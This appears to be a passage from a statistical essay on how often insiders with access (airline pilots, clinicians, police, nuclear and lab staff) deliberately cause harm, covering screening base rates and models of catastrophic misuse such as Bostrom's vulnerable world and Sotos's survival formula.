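Being punished for an improper search would be a poor predictor of grave acts, even if everyone who committed a grave act had first been punished for such a search. Suppose that were true, and that police staff committed grave acts at the pilots' middle rate of 0.6 per million person-years. Employers punish about 190 people per million each year for improper searches, so only about one in 300 of those punished would go on to commit a grave act.

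The relative risk could still be large. If half of all grave offenders came from the 1% of staff with a record of minor misuse, a person in that 1% would be about 100 times as likely to commit a grave offence as a colleague without one. An employer could reasonably take the minor step of withdrawing that person's access without treating him as a likely killer.

The reporters found far too few people to measure the link between smaller abuses and grave acts by following them over time. If the 575 punishments involved 575 different people, following them for ten years would give 5,750 person-years of observation. Even if they committed grave acts at 100 times the pilots' rate, the expected number would be about 0.35, with a 71% chance of seeing none.

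The minor cases show that the motives for misuse can be ordinary. The people involved wanted to check on a partner, win a bet or settle a dispute over resources, and their access happened to help. Screening for extremism or severe mental illness would have missed most of them.

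## What the cases share and where they differ

The highest rate recorded so far is for punished misuse of American police databases. It is nearly 3,000 times the lowest, which is for mass shootings by people with access to American military sites. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each count includes. The rates in the table use the middle count where a case has three, and where no event occurred they are 95% upper limits from the rule of three.

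| Group | Strict, middle and broad count | Person-years | Rate per million person-years (95% interval) | Least harm counted | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, 1980–2025 | 3, 6, 9 | 10 million | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.3) | A fatal crash of a passenger flight (the smallest killed 24) | Disputed and unresolved causes |
| British doctors and nurses, 1990–2025 | 6 convictions, 3 of them contested | 25 million | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.5) | Two murders | Killers nobody has found |
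| American pathogen scientists, 1980–2024 | 0, 1, 1 | 335,000 | 3.0 (0.08 to 17) | A fatal attack | One event at most |
| Nuclear plant workers | 0 | 100,000 to 14 million | Upper limit 0.2 to 30 | Mass casualties | How many workers could cause a disaster |
| American nuclear weapons staff, 1975–1990 | 0 | 1.65 million | Upper limit 1.8 | An unauthorised detonation | Hardly anyone could act alone |
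| Afghan soldiers and police, 2012 | 44, or 48 on the larger list | 327,000 | 135 (98 to 181) | Any recorded attack on the coalition | Clustering and unreported attacks |
| People with access to American military sites, 2005–2014 | 2 | 30 million | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.24) | Ten deaths | Estimated exposure |
| People with access to NSA systems, 2003–2013 | 12, or 15 with open cases | 320,000, if 30,000 had access | 37 (19 to 65) | An improper search | Number of people with access |
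| American police staff, 2013–2015 | 575 punishments | 3 million | 190 (176 to 208) | A punished improper search | Searches nobody noticed |
| AI company staff, 2024–2026 | 0, 3, 6 | 25,000 to 125,000 | 24 to 120 (5 to 350) | Any deliberate misuse | Cases that never became public |

### Which differences exceed the uncertainty

The Afghan rate for 2012 is far above the pilots' rate. The gap is too large to be chance, but the severity threshold can explain it. No attack by an Afghan soldier or policeman is known to have killed 20 coalition personnel, so at that threshold the Afghan count from 2008 to 2014 is zero in about 1.9 million person-years. This gives an upper limit of about 1.5 per million. The pilots' rate of 0.6 per million is below that limit, so the record is not enough to tell which group commits killings on that scale more often.

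The gap between pilots and British clinicians could easily be chance. If both groups had the same true rate, at least six of the twelve events would fall among the pilots about 10% of the time. Two unresolved crashes could strengthen the case for a real difference. The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel* reports that investigators of the Air India crash are increasingly focusing on deliberate pilot action, although India's accident bureau has denied reaching any conclusion. If that crash and China Eastern 5735 were both added to the middle count, the pilots' rate would rise to 0.8, and chance would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time. But if half of murderous clinicians escape detection, the clinicians' true rate is about 0.5, and the gap shrinks to less than twofold.

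Pilots and people at American military sites probably differ in how often they commit deliberate misuse. If the true rates were equal, pilots would account for six or more of the eight events only about 0.4% of the time. But that result depends on including the doubtful verdicts. On the strict count, which has three crashes and two shootings, the figure is 10%.

The pathogen scientists' rate is based on a single event, and its interval contains the rates for pilots and clinicians. The difference between police staff and people with NSA access is based on larger counts, but it depends on a guess about how many people could search the NSA's systems. If only 10,000 could, their rate would be 112, with an interval from 58 to 196, which overlaps the interval for the police.

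### Five points of comparison

| Case | Could the person act alone? | Could a colleague have stopped it? | Motive | Who had seen warning signs? | Time until someone identified the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanwings, 2015 | Yes, once the captain left | The captain tried from outside a locked door | Suicide | Private doctors | Days |
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | No | Two colleagues were in the cockpit and failed | Delusion | Airline doctors | Immediate |
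| Harold Shipman | Yes | Usually nobody was present | Unknown | A former employer, then a local doctor | 27 years |
| Niels Högel | Yes | Colleagues were nearby | To impress colleagues | Hospital staff | About 5 years |
| Anthrax letters, if Ivins sent them | Yes, at night | Nobody was present | Unproven, perhaps his career | A psychiatrist | About 7 years |
| Koeberg, 1982 | Yes, once on site | Nobody is known to have been present | Ideology | Nobody known | About 12 years |
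| Doel 4, 2014 | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Never |
| Fort Hood, 2009 | Yes | Not before 13 people were dead | Ideology and his coming deployment | Army superiors | Immediate |

Nearly all the insiders in these cases could do the harm alone. American nuclear weapons staff usually could not have acted alone, which may help explain their clean record, though that record is too short to prove it.

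A second person helps only if they recognise what is happening and have the time and means to stop it. Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues (2015) note in *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety* that the co-pilot and flight engineer in the Japan Airlines cockpit could not fully overcome the captain, even together. In a hospital, misuse is hard to recognise because a lethal injection looks like treatment.

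The BEA's list of earlier events includes four flights on which one pilot became ill or disturbed and a colleague landed the aircraft safely. On one of them, a British Airways flight in 1996, the first officer said he was frightened of the altitude. None of the four pilots is known to have tried to crash, so these flights show only that a colleague can manage an ill or disturbed pilot, which is easier than stopping one who is determined to crash. The BEA also thinks that another person's presence may be enough to prevent some suicides, by interrupting the suicidal person's narrow focus.

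Motives vary more than anything else in the comparison. Some pilots wanted to die, the Würselen nurse wanted a quiet shift, Wilkinson opposed apartheid, and Afghan attackers acted from a mixture of politics and personal anger. Even the pilots may have little in common with other people who commit homicide-suicide. Vuorio and colleagues cite a Swiss rate for 2001 of about one homicide-suicide offender per million people, close to the pilots' 0.6, but they note that these offenders usually kill relatives or acquaintances, while a pilot kills strangers. An employer who screened for any single motive would miss most of the people in the table.

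How long an act stays hidden also affects how complete the count is. The counts of crashes and mass shootings are probably close to complete, while the count of clinicians is a minimum.

### Why warning signs found afterwards do not make a test

In most of the cases someone had noticed something, but that doesn't show that the employer could have known. As with Ivins's psychiatric records, a sign found by looking back at an offender is useful as a test only once the employer knows how many harmless colleagues share it.

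Depression is an obvious candidate for a factor shared by pilots who deliberately crashed. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* reports that 1.9% to 12.6% of airline pilots have major depression, roughly the same as in the general population. Even if every pilot who deliberately crashed had been depressed, the middle estimate of the crash rate would imply only one deliberate crash for every 32,000 to 210,000 years of flying by depressed pilots.

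Suicidal thoughts are a more specific sign, but they are still common. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous online survey of 1,220 French airline pilots, 33 (2.7%) reported having such thoughts in the past year. If that share held worldwide, about 45,000 pilots would have suicidal thoughts in a year for each one who deliberately crashed an airliner. Pilots chose whether to answer, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the survey's figure would have to be thousands of times too high before suicidal thoughts could identify a future offender.

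The Germanwings co-pilot also passed several checks that could have excluded him. In 2008, the year he was selected, Lufthansa's training centre accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants, after tests of ability and personality and, for some, interviews with psychologists. His first depression began after he was selected. In 2010 the American regulator gave him a private pilot's medical certificate. The BEA takes this as a hint that an independent review in Germany might have passed him too. By then the first illness had ended and the later symptoms had not yet begun, though these decisions look poor in hindsight.

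### How many innocent people a test would flag

Suppose that one person in a million will commit a grave act, and that a test catches 90% of such people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people and catch an average of 0.9 offenders, or about 11,000 innocent people flagged for each offender caught. No psychological test is known to predict insider attacks nearly this well.

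A person flagged by the test would be about 90 times as likely as the average employee to be an offender, but the chance would still be only 1 in 11,000. If each offender would have killed 150 people, an employer would flag about 74 innocent people for every life saved. That might be acceptable if flagged employees had a private conversation with a doctor, but it would be much harder to defend if they lost their careers.

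A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two such tests in a row would catch 81% of offenders and wrongly flag 100 people in a million, or about 120 for each offender caught. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, a harmless pilot who fails a questionnaire because he was once depressed may well worry a psychiatrist for the same reason.

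This calculation can be compared with real figures from American pilot certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airline captains to hold a first-class medical certificate. According to the BEA, the FAA received 208,245 applications for these certificates in 2014 and refused 160 of them, or 0.08%, for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, obsessive-compulsive disorder or personality disorder. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of applications would have flagged about 2,080, which is 13 times as many.

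The applications include renewals, which are due every year for pilots under 40 and every six months for older ones, so they came from about 104,000 to 208,000 people. At the pilots' middle rate, that group would contain 0.06 to 0.12 offenders a year. Even if the refusals had caught every offender, the FAA would have refused 1,300 to 2,600 applications for each one. The refusals may still have been justified, because depression can also make an accident more likely. The list leaves out psychosis and bipolar disorder, so total psychiatric refusals were probably higher.

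The BEA's medical advisers doubted that more intensive examinations of every pilot would help. They considered the onset of sudden psychosis impossible to predict, and noted that a recurring disorder may leave no trace between episodes. A patient can also pretend to be well. Most expected extensive routine checks to needlessly ground healthy pilots for long periods. The BEA was more favourable to closer follow-up of pilots with a known history of mental illness. The same test would produce fewer false alarms for each offender in this much smaller group, but follow-up limited to the group would miss anyone without such a history.

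### Prevention without identifying anyone

Defenders of screening can reply that a count of offenders caught leaves out most of what screening is meant to do. A medical check may deter a dangerous person from applying, get a depressed pilot into treatment, or move someone to work where he can do less harm. Any of these may prevent an attack, but nobody will know whom the check stopped.

Treatment has the best evidence of the three, though that evidence concerns ordinary safety. Australia has allowed pilots to fly on antidepressants since 1987. A study cited by the BEA compared 481 holders of Australian aviation medical certificates who had been prescribed antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 with a similar group who had not. The treated group had 18 accidents against 15 in the other group, and 113 minor incidents against 131. Neither difference was statistically significant. The accident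 figures are compatible with anything from a 40% lower risk to more than double the risk, so they show only that treated pilots were not dramatically more dangerous. The study was too small to measure deliberate crashes. Even if all 481 had flown throughout the period, the expected number of deliberate crashes at the pilots' rate would be about 0.003.

The FAA already combines screening with treatment. In 2014, for the same set of psychiatric conditions, it granted 191 special certificates allowing pilots to fly and refused 160. Pilots who took one of the permitted antidepressants had to be stable on it for six months first.

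Moving staff to other posts is common in the French nuclear industry. EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, offers another post at the same salary to anyone it finds medically unfit. Its doctors told the BEA they were confident that this policy leads staff to report illness. They were describing their own system, though, and the BEA cites no figures that would test the claim.

Confidential support from colleagues is another way to reach people early. Each year, about 300 to 400 pilots at German airlines use one such programme, run by the Mayday foundation. The Germanwings co-pilot could have used it, but there is no record that he did. The BEA could not obtain reliable figures on how well these programmes work, partly because confidentiality prevents the programmes from keeping detailed records. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because people who never apply leave no record of why.

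### When fear of losing a licence hides illness

Screening can also make the danger worse if people hide illness to keep their jobs. An American medical advice service for pilots received calls from 1,200 pilots diagnosed with clinical depression between 1992 and 1997 whose doctors had recommended antidepressants. About 60% said they would refuse the drugs and keep flying, and 15% said they would take them without telling the FAA. Only 25% planned to take sick leave and return once cleared. The callers may not have done what they said, and because they were worried enough to call, they may not represent depressed pilots in general. The FAA also allowed pilots no antidepressants at the time, and its rules have since changed.

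Fatal accidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on what pilots say they will do. A 2003 study found traces of a common type of antidepressant in 61 pilots killed in American civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001. Only seven of them had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the FAA. Medical examinations had therefore missed most of these pilots, though this doesn't mean that the drugs or the illnesses caused the accidents.

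Many pilots still fear the consequences of reporting psychological symptoms. In the French survey, 28.3% of pilots did not want to tell their medical examiner about such symptoms because they feared losing their certificate, while 54% said they would report them if a procedure protected their career. *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*, based on interviews with American airline pilots, reports signs that some examiners lead pilots towards the "right" answers instead of assessing them properly. If so, examiners as well as pilots may be making the assessment less effective.

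Concealment weakens any test that relies on honest answers. If three-quarters of future offenders hid their symptoms, as three-quarters of the callers intended to, a test that caught 90% of those who answered honestly would catch about 23% of all offenders. Untreated illness may also get worse, so a rule that scares people away from doctors could increase the number of offenders as well as make them harder to detect.

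Most pilots who disclose an illness eventually fly again, though they may wait a long time. Up in the Sky's *Grote doorbraak voor mentale gezondheid van piloten* (2026) reports an FAA committee's finding that about 20% of pilots and air traffic controllers who disclose a mental health diagnosis fail at first, but only about 0.1% are permanently disqualified. FAA officials told the BEA that most refused applicants do not appeal or do not send the extra information needed, so the 0.1% figure may understate how many never return to work. The psychiatric review alone takes 150 to 180 days, and a grounded pilot may go unpaid during that time, according to WTOP News' *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026).

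American lawmakers and regulators are trying to make it easier for pilots to come forward about their mental health. According to AVweb's *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, the Senate unanimously passed a bill in September 2026 that would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical certification rules, but the House still had to approve the amended text. In November the FAA cut the wait after a pilot stops taking antidepressants from 90 days to 60. Pilots already cleared to take them may now fly once they have been stable for 30 days after a dose change. KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers* had described a possible three-month wait. It is too early to know whether more pilots will come forward.

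### Intent, attempt and completed act

Each rate in the first table comes from a system that already had controls, such as the colleague beside an airline pilot. The rates therefore measure completed acts, and the number of people who wanted to cause harm, or tried to, may be much higher. Two lines of arithmetic connect the three:

Rate of attempts = rate of intent × share of those people who try

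Rate of completed acts = rate of attempts × (1 − chance of being stopped)

Here the rate of intent means the number of people per person-year who form a serious wish to do the harm. Selection lowers that rate, deterrence lowers the share of those people who try, and a colleague or a safety system raises the chance that an attempt is stopped.

The same number of crashes could result from very different numbers of attempts. The table starts from the pilots' middle rate of 0.6 completed acts per million person-years. The last column shows what would happen if a thousand people made attempts at the same rate with nothing to stop them.

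| Chance of being stopped | Attempts per million person-years | A thousand people with nothing to stop them: one completed act every |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 1,700 years |
| 50% | 1.2 | 830 years |
| 90% | 6 | 170 years |
| 99% | 60 | 17 years |

Nobody knows which row is right for airlines. Besides the six crashes, there is one well-known failed attempt, by the off-duty pilot who tried to cut the engines of the Horizon Air flight in 2023. Those numbers would put the chance of being stopped at one in seven, or 14%. The true chance could be much higher, because a crash always comes to light but a colleague who talks a pilot out of an attempt may never report it.

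Regulators generally accept a risk of up to 1% a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. The BEA argues that the risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least 100 times lower, or no more than 0.01% a year. This target, equal to 100 per million pilot-years, is about 170 times the rate of completed crashes. Most pilots with such a disorder may never try to crash, and colleagues may stop some who do, so the crash rate cannot show whether airlines meet the target.

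An act also counts as an attempt only if the insider intended the outcome in question. Many of the people who damaged nuclear plants probably never wanted to cause a disaster, so the rate of attempted disasters should exclude their acts.

The chance of being stopped can vary within a system too, because insiders can choose when to act. The Germanwings co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, so the captain's presence for most of the flight gave little protection. Controls can also change how many people try. If a planner stops requiring a colleague's presence or an audit, some people who had expected to fail may decide to act, and the rate of completed acts could rise by more than the table implies.

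## What happens to the rates when one person's reach grows

To apply one of these rates to a new system, a planner can multiply it by the number of people who will have access. At one event per million person-years, a thousand people would produce one event every 1,000 years, and ten million people would produce ten a year. The three rates below roughly span the recorded rates for acts that killed people, excluding Afghanistan.

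| People with access | At 0.1 per million person-years | At 1 per million | At 10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One event every 10,000 years | One every 1,000 years | One every 100 years |
| 100,000 | One every 100 years | One every 10 years | One a year |
| 10 million | One a year | Ten a year | 100 a year |

Multiplying an existing rate by a larger number of people works only if the new people resemble the old ones. Lufthansa's training centre accepted 6% of its applicants in the year it selected the Germanwings co-pilot, and an organisation that gives access to ten million people cannot be nearly as selective. The controls also have to be similar, because a system that lets people act alone could have a much higher rate. Finally, the rate has to stay constant over time, and the Afghan rate rose tenfold in four years.

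Even when one act inspires another, the average number of events is still the number of people times the rate per person, as long as the observed rate already includes the copies. But imitation changes how events are spread over time. An average of ten a year could mean about ten every year, or a hundred in one year out of ten and none in the other nine.

The multiplication also leaves out how many people each act would kill. The six crashes in the pilots' middle count killed an average of 95 people, because that is roughly how many were on board. If one person could kill a million, the planner would need to know whether as many people would be willing to act.

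### Incidental harm and chosen harm

Two simple models lead to opposite conclusions. In the *incidental-harm* model, the person wants something else, such as to die or to settle a grievance, and uses whatever tool is available. The number of deaths depends on the tool, so one with 10,000 times the reach causes 10,000 times as many deaths at the same rate of misuse. In the *chosen-harm* model, the person decides how many people to kill, and fewer people are willing as the number rises.

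Both models fit one formula. If r is the rate of acts that kill at least 100 people, the rate of acts that kill at least x people is r × (100/x)^a, up to the limit of the person's reach. The exponent a measures how fast willingness falls as the death toll rises. If a is 1, a tenth as many people are willing to kill ten times as many victims. If a is 0, as in the incidental-harm model, the size of the toll deters nobody.

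Suppose that a million people have access and that r is one per million person-years, a little above the pilots' middle rate. If nobody can kill more than 100 people, every version of the model gives one act and 100 deaths a year. The table shows the results when each person can kill up to a million people. The averages in the last column include smaller acts.

| Model | Acts that kill a million people | Average deaths a year |
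|---|---|---|
| Incidental harm (a = 0) | One a year | 1,000,000 |
| Chosen harm, a = 0.5 | One every 100 years | About 20,000 |
| Chosen harm, a = 1 | One every 10,000 years | About 1,000 |
| Chosen harm, a = 2 | One every 100 million years | About 200 |

Real offenders are probably a mixture. If 99% of them choose their harm with an exponent of 1 and 1% don't care about the toll, that 1% would commit one act a century that kills a million people. They would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year, about ten times as many as the other 99%. A planner who knew only the typical offender's motive would therefore know very little about the danger.

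*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as N × P × H, where N is the number of attacks a year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds and H is the expected harm from a success. This is correct for one well-defined kind of attack. But an analyst who takes N from a record of small attacks and combines it with a much larger H is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the harm is incidental to the attackers, so that they would attack just as often if they expected to kill more people.

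### What suicidal pilots suggest

Pilots offer a rough test because some fly alone and others carry about a hundred passengers. American private pilots killed themselves in their aircraft at a rate of about 2 per million pilot-years, usually with nobody else on board. The middle rate for airline pilots is 0.6. If reluctance to kill passengers explains the whole gap, a roughly hundredfold rise in deaths cut the rate by only a factor of three. That gives an exponent of about 0.26, which is much closer to the exponent for incidental harm than to 1. In the example above, it would mean one act killing a million people every 11 years.

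Medical checks and the presence of a colleague also lower the airline rate, so reluctance may explain even less of the gap. But the true gap may be wider, because many private pilots rarely fly.

The comparison also leaves out airline pilots who killed themselves without crashing an airliner. Worldwide, about 90 people per million die by suicide each year. If airline pilots do so at even half that rate, only about one in 75 of those who kill themselves does it by crashing an airliner full of people. The rest may have wanted to spare the passengers, or may simply have found another method easier. So it seems that a small minority of suicidal pilots go ahead despite the passengers. This is hard to apply to systems such as pathogens, which are no use to someone who mainly wants a quick death.

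Rodney Wilkinson, who timed his bombs at Koeberg to avoid casualties, is a clearer example of chosen harm.

### Would anybody use such a power?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that there would always be some people willing to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual", a term quoted in *civilizational vulnerabilities*. His vulnerable world hypothesis, summarised in *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives.

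His premise, in a passage that *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes, is that however reckless or self-defeating an action may be, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose" it. In the formula, willingness falls as the toll rises but never reaches zero. In the case he calls "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that this residual fraction alone would be enough to cause devastation.

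Bostrom's conclusion depends on how many such people there are, but he gives only a reason to expect some and doesn't measure the number. This weakens his argument, because the fraction could be so small that it includes nobody. At one in a billion, there would be about eight such people alive today, but at one in 100 billion there would probably be none.

The risk also depends on whether the people who would misuse a system get access to it. Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would use a weapon that could end civilisation, and a million people have access to one. If access were random, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the 800 had it. But people who want to do harm may seek access. If they were 100 times as likely as others to get it, about ten of them would have it.

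In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Émile P. Torres, who earlier published as Phil Torres, tries to describe who these people might be. Torres compares two worlds. In one, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In the other, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can use it. The first world would be safer if nobody in it wanted to use the weapons, even though more people could use them. In the transfer calculation, a large number of people multiplied by a rate of zero is still zero.

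*The map of agents which may create x-risks* cites Torres's list of five kinds of agent: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Each might cause a catastrophe through error or terror. The paper proposes adding superpowers. Most of the insiders in the record who killed people would count as idiosyncratic actors, since they had private reasons and belonged to no movement.

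A catalogue like this shows that some people wish to kill everyone, and that more than one ideology can lead to that wish. But it can't give a rate. People who write that humanity should die have usually had no means of killing it, so nobody knows how many would go through with it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, also asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, a question based on Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom". The answer might be an organisation that didn't want a catastrophe, which a count of deliberate misuse would miss.

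### Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps

Someone willing to kill many people must also be able to do it. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps from intent to release, to find out whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with extensive resources.

The model rests on three assumptions. First, an actor has to pass every step, and the steps are independent. Second, the chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest. Third, power follows a *power law*, in which the number of actors falls by the same factor with each tenfold rise in power, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

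As an invented example of how these assumptions interact, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among the weak | Expected successes among the strong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |

Strong actors carry out nearly all successful attacks that require seven steps, even though weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. But weak actors carry out most of the successful attacks that require only three. Sandberg and Nelson likewise conclude that the perpetrator of an attack would probably be powerful, but that weak actors could quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps fell. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step does the most to limit who succeeds.

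An employee of a pathogen laboratory already has the training, equipment and material that an outsider would need to acquire, so he has fewer steps to complete. Under the model, even an employee with little money or influence could therefore have as good a chance of success as a strong actor.

Technology can also shorten the chain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the chain to ESM3, an AI model used in biology, and judges that it could make four of the seven steps easier. If those four steps were certain to succeed, only three would remain uncertain, and the expected number of successes among the weak actors above would rise 10,000-fold. That is an extreme case, because the paper's judgement is subjective and is only that the steps could become easier.

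The assumption that steps are independent is doubtful, since someone who succeeds at one difficult task is probably good at the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* avoids the assumption by defining the chance of passing each step *given* success at all the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the exact chance of passing every step, but the later ones are hard to estimate because almost nobody has reached those steps.

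Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects that the steps are far from equally difficult. He argues that one is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it, and that new biological and AI tools do little to make it easier. On his account, poorly resourced people could not cause a global catastrophe, however many there were. His estimate is theoretical because there is no data on such attacks. If he is right, the hard step protects the world less well from insiders than from lone outsiders, because insiders might work for an organisation that has already completed it.

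*how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, by contrast, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. But in an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but argue that the wider field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and terrorist groups.

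### How long would a civilisation last?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, goes directly to the extreme case, in which a single act ends civilisation. He uses two numbers. E is how many people, groups or states control a means of doing it, and P is the chance that any one of them will do it in a given year. If they act independently and one act is enough, the probability that civilisation survives for y years is

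C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(E × P) when P is small. The risk reaches 1% in about a seventieth of that time and 5% in about a fourteenth.

To estimate how large E might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, roughly 180,000 of them on five or more articles. These people might be able to end civilisation if someone invented a suitable technique, though he doesn't claim that they could now. If 10,000 of them could, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of doing so, the cumulative risk would reach 1% in about ten years and 50% in about 700.

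In a more worrying scenario, hospitals employ a million people to engineer viruses as treatments for individual patients. Keeping the risk below 1% over even ten years would then require a P below one in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature.

The median survival time depends heavily on P, for which Sotos had no data. The insider record seems to offer some, but it applies directly only if the death toll doesn't affect people's willingness to act. In that case, with 180,000 people and a rate of one per million person-years, the median is about four years. If ending civilisation meant killing all eight billion people, and willingness fell in inverse proportion to the death toll above 100, the median would be about 300 million years. The shallower decline suggested by the pilots gives about 440 years. The same formula and workforce can therefore give an alarming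 or reassuring result, depending on P, which nobody has measured. Sotos also includes accidents in P, which would shorten all three times.

Sotos calls his results a best case for any given average P, because variation in P would only make survival less likely. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, although the effect is tiny unless a few of them are very dangerous. At the extreme, someone acquires the technology specifically to end civilisation, and civilisation's expected lifespan drops to almost nothing. But he is wrong if everyone has the same P but we don't know what it is. If E × P is 0.001 a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%. If E × P is equally likely to be zero or 0.002, the average is the same, but the chance of survival is 57%.

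Sotos argues that a defence would have to work against every possible attack, and that a government would have to detect the attack, then produce and distribute a remedy before the damage spread. A new attack could also appear as soon as the old one had a remedy. These are reasons to doubt that E would fall to zero, but partial defences would still help. In his model an act never fails, so a defence that stopped nine attacks in ten would multiply the survival time by ten. If the number of people with access grows by 1% a year, however, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

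Sotos generalised a 2013 model by Joshua Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that such a species would last 8,000 years on average. At that rate there would be about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so the population would crash almost at once and then survive largely because few potential attackers were left. Comparing the two models shows that how long a species lasts depends heavily on whether a single attack is enough to end it.

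Sotos also suggests that his model could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. After 80 times the median survival time, only about one civilisation in 10^24 would remain. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses optimistic assumptions about how often civilisations arise and calculates from the lack of contact that they typically last no more than about 5,000 years. If they arise less often, they could last much longer, so the lack of contact is poor evidence about how they end.

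### Predicting large events from small ones

Another approach is to estimate how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and then extend the curve. Clauset and Woodard (2012) did this for terrorism in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data, happening somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007.

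They took 13,274 deadly attacks and removed the New York attack so it could not influence the answer. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500 people. They fitted a curve to the *tail* of the distribution, meaning the attacks that killed at least ten people. If F is the probability under that curve that one attack kills fewer than 2,749 people, the probability that at least one of n attacks reaches that number is 1 − F^n. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, to allow for chance, and averaged the results.

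| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The attack was therefore not an anomaly, though it killed more than five times as many people as the next largest. The forecast chance of another on that scale between 2012 and 2021 was 19% to 46% if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4% to 12% if there were about 400. A single decade could not show which curve was right, because all of these percentages are compatible with such an attack either happening or not.

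The curves agree fairly well at 2,749 deaths because that is not far beyond the data. They separate further out, where the log-normal and the stretched exponential fall faster than any power law. Clauset and Woodard's power-law estimate has an exponent of 1.4 in the formula for chosen harm, so attacks with ten times the deaths are about 25 times as rare. Even if the power law is right, the quoted error of 0.1 either way on that exponent makes the rate of million-death attacks uncertain by a factor of ten.

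Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolated a power law much further. They assumed one attack a year and used an exponent of about 0.5 from earlier studies of biological and chemical attacks. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then 5 billion to the power −0.5, or 0.000014. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation. With Clauset and Woodard's exponent of 1.4, the same formula gives a chance about 500 million times smaller.

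A curve that fits past attacks well also doesn't explain why large ones are rare. Few terrorists may want to kill thousands, or many may want to but lack the means, and either would produce the same curve. If many wanted to but lacked the means, the curve would be far too low for people with greater reach, but it could still be roughly right if few were willing.

Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that they assume a process that stays the same over time, and that past prevention efforts have already shaped their data. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) raises the broader difficulty of predicting rare events from history alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard reply that the worldwide pattern is so regular that the frequency of less severe attacks may be a good guide to the probability of large ones. They admit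 that nobody knows why the pattern is so regular, which makes it hard to say when it would stop holding.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

If an insider had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count the event. Every surviving civilisation in Sotos's model has a record of zero, because the model ends with the first such act. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each faced a 1% risk of extinction per year and another 1,000 faced a risk of 0.01%. After a century, about 370 of the first group and 990 of the second would still exist, and none of them would have any such event on record.

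People disagree about what those historians should conclude. On one view, their clean record is no evidence about the risk, because it is the only record they could have observed, so the rule of three doesn't apply. On another, their survival is evidence, because it was about 2.7 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Someone who took the second view and first thought the two risks equally likely would end up 73% confident in the lower one, so a hundred years of survival would provide only a little reassurance.

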